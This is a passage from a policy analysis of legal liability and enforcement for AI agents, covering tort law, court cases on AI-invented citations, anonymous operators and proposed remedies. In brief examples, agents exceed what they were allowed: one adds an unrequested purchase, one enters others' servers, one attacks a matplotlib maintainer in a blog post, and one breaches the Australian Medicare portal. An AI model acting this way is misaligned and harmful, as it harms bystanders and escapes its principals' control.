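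Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record every time one agent hands work to another. The record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. Each agent would also need an identity that outsiders could verify, because even with a perfect log, Alice wouldn't know whom to sue if the agent were anonymous. Technical standards for both are already in development. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions.

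In the membership example, these records would show that the assistant never mentioned money and that the booking agent added the purchase, so a court could reasonably put most of the blame on the second company. But if all three agents had followed sensible rules and the harm came only from how those rules combined, the records would show what happened but not that anyone was at fault.

Legislators would still need a rule for cases where everyone took reasonable care. One of Srinivasan's suggestions is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless the developer can show otherwise. This seems the best starting point for consumers. Alice knows which assistant she used, and its developer can decide which outside agents the assistant may recruit, or insist on a contract with their owners.

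### Refining the law or replacing it

Herbosch argues that AI agents require only refinements to tort law, and that many scholars exaggerate how different AI is from other complicated products. The category of harm is usually foreseeable, which is enough for negligence, and courts already handle uncertain causes in medical cases. Most of IMDA's group also thought existing law could deal with many cases, though it might need some adaptation.

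In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, a glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange tried to reverse the trades, arguing that the other side must have known they were a mistake. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court considered what the programmer knew when writing the relevant program, and it upheld the trades. The case shows that judges can adapt old principles to software, but this test would be harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own methods. One judge disagreed with the test even for these programs, and would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the result as an error.

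Some of Herbosch's refinements are substantial. US product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, but for design defects the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so developers would often be liable no matter how careful they had been. When judging an agent's design, courts would also consider whether it would have been better not to use AI at all. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, but the better they understood the agent, the more care they would have to take.

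Herbosch would therefore generally move the remaining $500 from the victim to the developer. The main exceptions are cases where a deployer knowingly took the risk, and cases where an agent brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it. In the second case, insurance or public money would cover part of the harm. Many supporters of new rules want something quite close to this approach. The EU has already made a similar change for some losses through its product liability directive.

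*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence law can't work well when an AI system is so complex that nobody can identify the fault, and considers liability without proof of fault a viable solution. It notes that US product liability was meant to solve this problem but has moved back towards a negligence standard for designs and warnings.

Other proposals would change more than liability. According to The Regulatory Review, Christina Lee argues that developers act as "shadow principals", who continue to influence an agent while it works for someone else. She would adapt the duties of agency law to cover them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents for high-stakes settings to refuse illegal acts, and would place legal duties on the agents themselves. Such an agent might not have broken into Z's servers, but if it had, its legal duty wouldn't have compensated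 anyone, because the agent has no money.

The weakest part of Herbosch's argument is its assumption that today's AI systems perform specific tasks and so cause predictable kinds of harm. That is true of a tool that reads medical scans, but less true of an assistant like Alice's, which can do almost anything a person can in a web browser. Herbosch accepts that the analysis may have to change as agents become more autonomous.

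Judges could make many of these refinements without new legislation, but only as cases reach them. A court could decide that Company Y should have stopped its agent from entering other people's servers. Courts are much less able to choose in advance which company must pay first, or to make every company in a chain of agents keep compatible logs. Those changes probably need legislation, even if the rest of tort law stays mostly the same.

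## Why supervision norms are hard to enforce across industries

A rule that supervisors must check an agent's work achieves little if nobody finds out when they don't. Lawyers who skip the check are probably the easiest to catch. Their opponents have good reason to look up the cases they cite, the judge may do the same, and every document is signed by someone who could lose their licence. Court records therefore give a fair idea of what enforcement can achieve in good conditions.

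### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly cases that don't exist. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin had logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

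The fall may be real, but it is probably smaller than it looks. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 entries in the database in its update of 10 October. The database then grew by 150 entries in about six weeks but held only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must be earlier decisions. The figures for recent quarters will probably keep rising as Charlotin finds more decisions.

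Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, not to punishment. Subtler errors, which are harder to detect, may also be replacing invented cases.

None of these numbers is an error rate. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers court decisions, not all fake citations. If 1,000 decisions a year deal with fake citations and courts receive 100,000 AI-assisted documents, the rate of detected cases is 1%. If courts receive 10 million, it is 0.01%. Nobody knows how many such documents courts receive, so people can draw opposite conclusions from the same list. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, while *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) calls them a "recurring systemic problem".

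Most of the cases also appear to concern chatbots, not agents. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people caught were most often using chatbots, but courts often don't find out which tool produced the error. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the database doesn't identify the tool in 466 of them. The cases show how courts enforce a duty to check a document, but they are much weaker evidence about supervising an agent that takes fifty actions and leaves nothing for an opposing party to check.

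### What happens to the people caught

Langham took these American figures from the database on 27 July 2026. The percentages are shares of all cases in each period.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Monetary sanctions | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Referrals to disciplinary bodies | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

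In the table, the share of cases that led to a fine or a referral fell by more than half, while the mix of lawyers and other people hardly changed. This doesn't really support Langham's conclusion that judges have run out of patience. The true fall could be smaller, since some judges may have imposed sanctions after Langham counted.

The penalties also vary a lot. By Vaquill's count, the median payment in American cases involving lawyers is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, though these figures include both fines and opponents' legal fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000. In a federal appeal in Chicago, the majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of errors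 (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*).

Honesty after a mistake seems to matter nearly as much as the mistake itself. In one of the orders Vaquill collected, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In another, a Colorado lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. Considering honesty when setting penalties is sensible because it gives people a reason to report mistakes that a court might otherwise never notice.

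### The Ayinde ruling

The English High Court dealt with two cases together in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In the first, a homeless man wanted a London council to house him temporarily, and his barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that don't exist. The council's solicitor asked for copies. The law centre that had hired the barrister sent a reply she had drafted, which called the errors "cosmetic". A judge ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

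A lawyer whose document cited fake cases denied using AI to prepare it. In the High Court's view, either she had cited the fake cases deliberately or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, and each would be contempt of court. But the court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and the people who trained and supervised her might share the fault. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

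In the second case, a man claimed £89.4 million from two banking companies. His side gave the court 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that don't exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. His solicitor had relied on the client's research, some of it from AI tools, without checking it.

By January 2024, the legal profession's two regulators and the barristers' professional body had all published warnings about AI. The High Court concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient". It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had. This moves part of the burden from the individual lawyer to whoever runs the organisation.

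Enforcement has had mixed results so far. In March 2026 the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) decided its first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. The lawyer had cited non-existent cases, and the tribunal ordered his removal from the register of foreign lawyers although nobody had alleged dishonesty. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents by October, compared with two or three in February 2025. Lawyers or law firms account for 18% of them and people without a lawyer for 64%. Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by then. The ruling may have prevented some incidents, but it did not end the problem.

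### Workers whom nobody can strike off

A judge can fine self-represented litigants or dismiss their claims, but can't refer them to a professional regulator, because they don't have one. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count.

Outside court, most workers are in the same position, since only about one in five American workers holds an occupational licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If Hannah Price approved 600 donor merges without reading them, her charity could dismiss her, but she could supervise another agent the following week and her new employer might never hear about it. If personal data were lost, the data protection regulator could investigate the charity, but it would examine how the charity handled data, not whether Price should supervise agents.

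A register of agent supervisors is possible, but the cost of licensing millions of office workers would be hard to justify. Their employers are easier to hold to account because there are fewer of them, they can be located, and they have money to pay penalties.

### Poor supervision that leaves no trace

The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, cited two non-existent cases in a High Court document in 2025. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that nobody identified them when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. The prosecution's own junior barrister later questioned them, shortly before the other side did. The next written argument left the cases out without explaining that they were false. Since the invented cases went undetected for months even with a judge and an opponent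 involved, an unread approval in an ordinary office could go unnoticed indefinitely.

Science has weaker checks than the courts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. A fake reference in a paper rarely harms an identifiable person who will complain, unlike a fake case cited in court, which harms the other side.

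It is harder to verify that a supervisor checked an agent's work than that a reference exists. If she approves a list of merges that happens to be correct, the result is the same whether or not she read it. Her carelessness becomes visible only when the agent makes a mistake, and perhaps not even then. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes the same point about lawyers, noting that the public sees only cases where someone got caught and the court reported it.

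### Operators who stay anonymous

In February 2026, an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting program matplotlib, in a blog post for rejecting its code. He couldn't tell who was running the agent and publicly asked that person to get in touch. Someone did a few days later, but anonymously.

Even a perfect rule about supervising agents would not have helped Shambaugh at that point, because he could not identify anyone to complain about. He could have asked a court to make a website disclose the account holder's details, but that takes time and money, and the website might have had only a disposable email address. If an agent uses a model on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to trace the customer, but there may be no company to ask when someone runs both the agent and the model at home.

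### Agents that cross borders and remits

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal could order a foreign lawyer removed from the register in England and Wales, but it had no power over his right to practise in the country where he qualified. AI agents make this gap in authority more common, because an agent in one country can act in another without anyone travelling. When an American company's agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, Australian officials had to deal with a company whose staff, logs and servers were largely abroad.

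Gaps also appear within one country. A shopping agent that arranges credit may concern the consumer, financial and data protection regulators, and each may reasonably assume another is handling it. Firms that spoke to the DRCF, the forum of four British regulators, asked for common standards covering everything a customer does with an agent, and for rules compatible with the EU's. They also complained that agents act far faster than anyone can review them. Even if an agent took only nine seconds to act, a regulator that needs a foreign counterpart's help may wait months for the records.

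### Employers who reward speed

The law centre in *Ayinde* was a charity with little public funding and a very large caseload, and it didn't normally check the cases its barristers cited. The barrister said she had an extremely busy practice during the second half of her training and that nobody had checked her written work, although her chambers disputed that she had lacked supervision. The High Court rightly replied that an overstretched charity with vulnerable clients has all the more reason to maintain standards, but the ruling gave the charity no additional staff to do so.

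Large firms have the same problem. The High Court's examples include a California case in which lawyers at the international firm K&L Gates failed to check research that another firm had sent them. When the judge questioned part of it, they filed a corrected version that still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

Fines of the usual size barely reduce what a firm saves by skipping checks. Suppose a firm files 1,000 documents a year and saves $100 on each by skipping half an hour of checking. If two of them each lead to the median payment of $3,000, the firm is still $94,000 better off. A law firm has other reasons to check, such as the risk of losing clients or licences. A company that uses agents to update a customer database has fewer, especially if the customers never learn why their records are wrong. At such a company, an employee who insists on reading everything may seem slow rather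 than careful.

### Definitions that don't match

Counts of violations can differ, even for something as simple as fake citations in one country. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database contained 1,058 American cases. The UNC Law Library found 889 cases marked as involving fake citations on the legal research service Lexis and 797 on its competitor Westlaw.

Agent incidents would be harder to count because jurisdictions define "deployer" differently. A rule that "the deployer must report serious harm" would apply to different companies in Colorado, the EU and South Korea. The word "autonomous" is ambiguous too. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at every step, while philosophers use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. If a company explains an accident by saying that its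 agent acted autonomously, listeners may hear the second meaning and stop asking who gave the agent its permissions.

Firms told the DRCF that regulators should set duties according to how much autonomy a system has, not whether it is "agentic". This is fairer but harder to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether an agent can make payments, but would have much more trouble proving that it was too autonomous for its job.

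### Postponements in Europe and Colorado

Legislators could remove some of these obstacles, but several have recently delayed or dropped their rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims based on fault therefore remain under the separate laws of the EU's 27 member countries, although the new product liability rules will help with injuries and some other losses.

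The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including employers' duty to provide human oversight. For systems such as those that screen job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards weren't ready and some countries hadn't set up the necessary authorities. The missing standards are a reasonable excuse for a company that wants to comply and can't yet tell how, but the delay leaves job applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

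Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect, because he worried about its effect on the technology industry and about states adopting conflicting rules. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before the new start date, with a narrower law whose duties begin in January 2027.

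Medsker and Virmani describe the European changes as a "regulatory retreat". The description also fits Colorado, but not every rule-maker is retreating. The UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification that the legal authorities cited in court filings exist and are accurately cited. This rule is much easier to apply than a general duty to prevent discrimination, because the lawyer's duty is clear and a clerk can check whether she met it.

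### Which remedy removes which obstacle

| Remedy | Obstacle it mainly removes | What it doesn't reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering agents or their operators | Anonymity | Careless people who have registered | Less privacy, and delays for harmless users |
| Compulsory incident reports | Harm that outsiders never hear about | Carelessness that hasn't yet caused harm | Staff time, and fear of lawsuits |
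| Duties on employers | Lack of a disciplinary body; pressure for speed | People who work alone or use agents at home | Inspectors, and paperwork for small firms |
| Conditions in public contracts | Differing definitions, because the contract supplies its own | Companies that don't sell to the government | Fewer small bidders |
| Joint work by regulators | Gaps between remits and, with treaties or agreements, between countries | Countries that don't take part | Slower decisions |

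Registration would have helped Shambaugh only if the agent's operator had registered. British drone owners generally have to register and label their drones, but those who intend to misbehave are the least likely to do it. A register of agents would work better if websites refused unregistered ones. Firms suggested to the DRCF a similar measure, which they call "Know-Your-Agent" checks. Some anonymity is justified, for example when a dissident uses an agent to publish documents. A website could protect most users and still give victims someone to sue by keeping the operator's name private unless a court orders its disclosure.

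Incident reports need a high threshold. If a shop's agent takes 500 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a rule that every harmful action be reported would require about 180 reports a year from that shop. With 50,000 such shops, the regulator would receive about 9 million reports a year and could read hardly any. A better rule would require reports only of injuries, large losses, break-ins and exposed personal data. European and British data protection law already gives organisations 72 hours to report many personal data breaches to the regulator, so a report about an agent could use the same form.

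Companies may hide incidents if their reports become evidence against them. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation reported within ten days. A scheme for agents could reduce fines in the same way without taking away a victim's right to compensation. Courts might start with something simpler. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to make US courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office, which would provide better data on punishments but not on errors that nobody caught. The newsletter also describes Shay Elbaum's proposal that people who cite an unpublished case attach a copy, which would prevent many fake citations and add only a few pages.

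Legal duties on employers seem the most promising way to enforce supervision norms across many industries at once. Britain's workplace safety law already imposes such duties, and an inspector can order a factory to repair a dangerous machine before it hurts anyone. An equivalent law for agents could require employers to give supervisors enough time and authority, and to test occasionally whether supervisors notice planted mistakes. An inspector could then see from the results that an approval step wasn't working, even if no customer had complained. The law would also protect an employee who refused to approve work she hadn't had time to read. But inspectors are expensive, and a small dental practice might spend more on records than it saved by using an agent.

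A government can act faster as a customer than as a regulator. A city council that buys an agent to answer questions about housing benefit could require human approval before the agent closes a claim, logs that the council can inspect, and a named person at the supplier who must respond within a day. If the supplier broke these terms, the council could withhold payment without having to show that anyone had been harmed. Too many conditions would favour large suppliers with legal departments, so it would be sensible to keep the list short and apply the strictest conditions only to agents that can affect someone's home or income.

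Joint work by regulators costs relatively little because it uses powers they already have. The four British regulators could agree which of them receives complaints about shopping agents first. Firms suggested to the DRCF that an agent's authority should expire when its task is finished, so that an agent used to find a mortgage stops once the customer has one. A shared rule like this would save each regulator from writing its own, but it would not bind a foreign company with no staff or assets in Britain unless that company's government agreed to help.

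### The case for leaving the norms voluntary

Fixed rules can become outdated quickly. Singapore revised its voluntary framework for agents within months, and the EU had to amend its AI Act before the high-risk duties began. If Charlotin is right that better tools explain most of the fall in fake citations, builders may solve some problems faster than regulators can. A law requiring every company to approve each action by hand would have mandated a method that works badly. Nobody has shown which supervision rules prevent the most harm, so it may be wise to let organisations try different ones first.

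These are good reasons not to write a detailed code into law, but less convincing reasons to have no compulsory rules at all. The lawyers in *Ayinde* had clear, free and sensible guidance but didn't follow it. Voluntary norms mostly influence people who were already inclined to be careful, while the losses often fall on others, such as a tenant whose claim an agent has wrongly closed. Waiting for better technology also doesn't help people who are harmed in the meantime.

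Legislators could therefore leave the methods of supervision voluntary and make a few basic duties compulsory, such as reporting serious harm and being identifiable when one's agent acts on other people's systems. Neither duty depends on how the agent works, so neither should need rewriting whenever models improve. A freelance web designer whose agent never harms anyone might comply by spending a few minutes a year keeping her contact details up to date.
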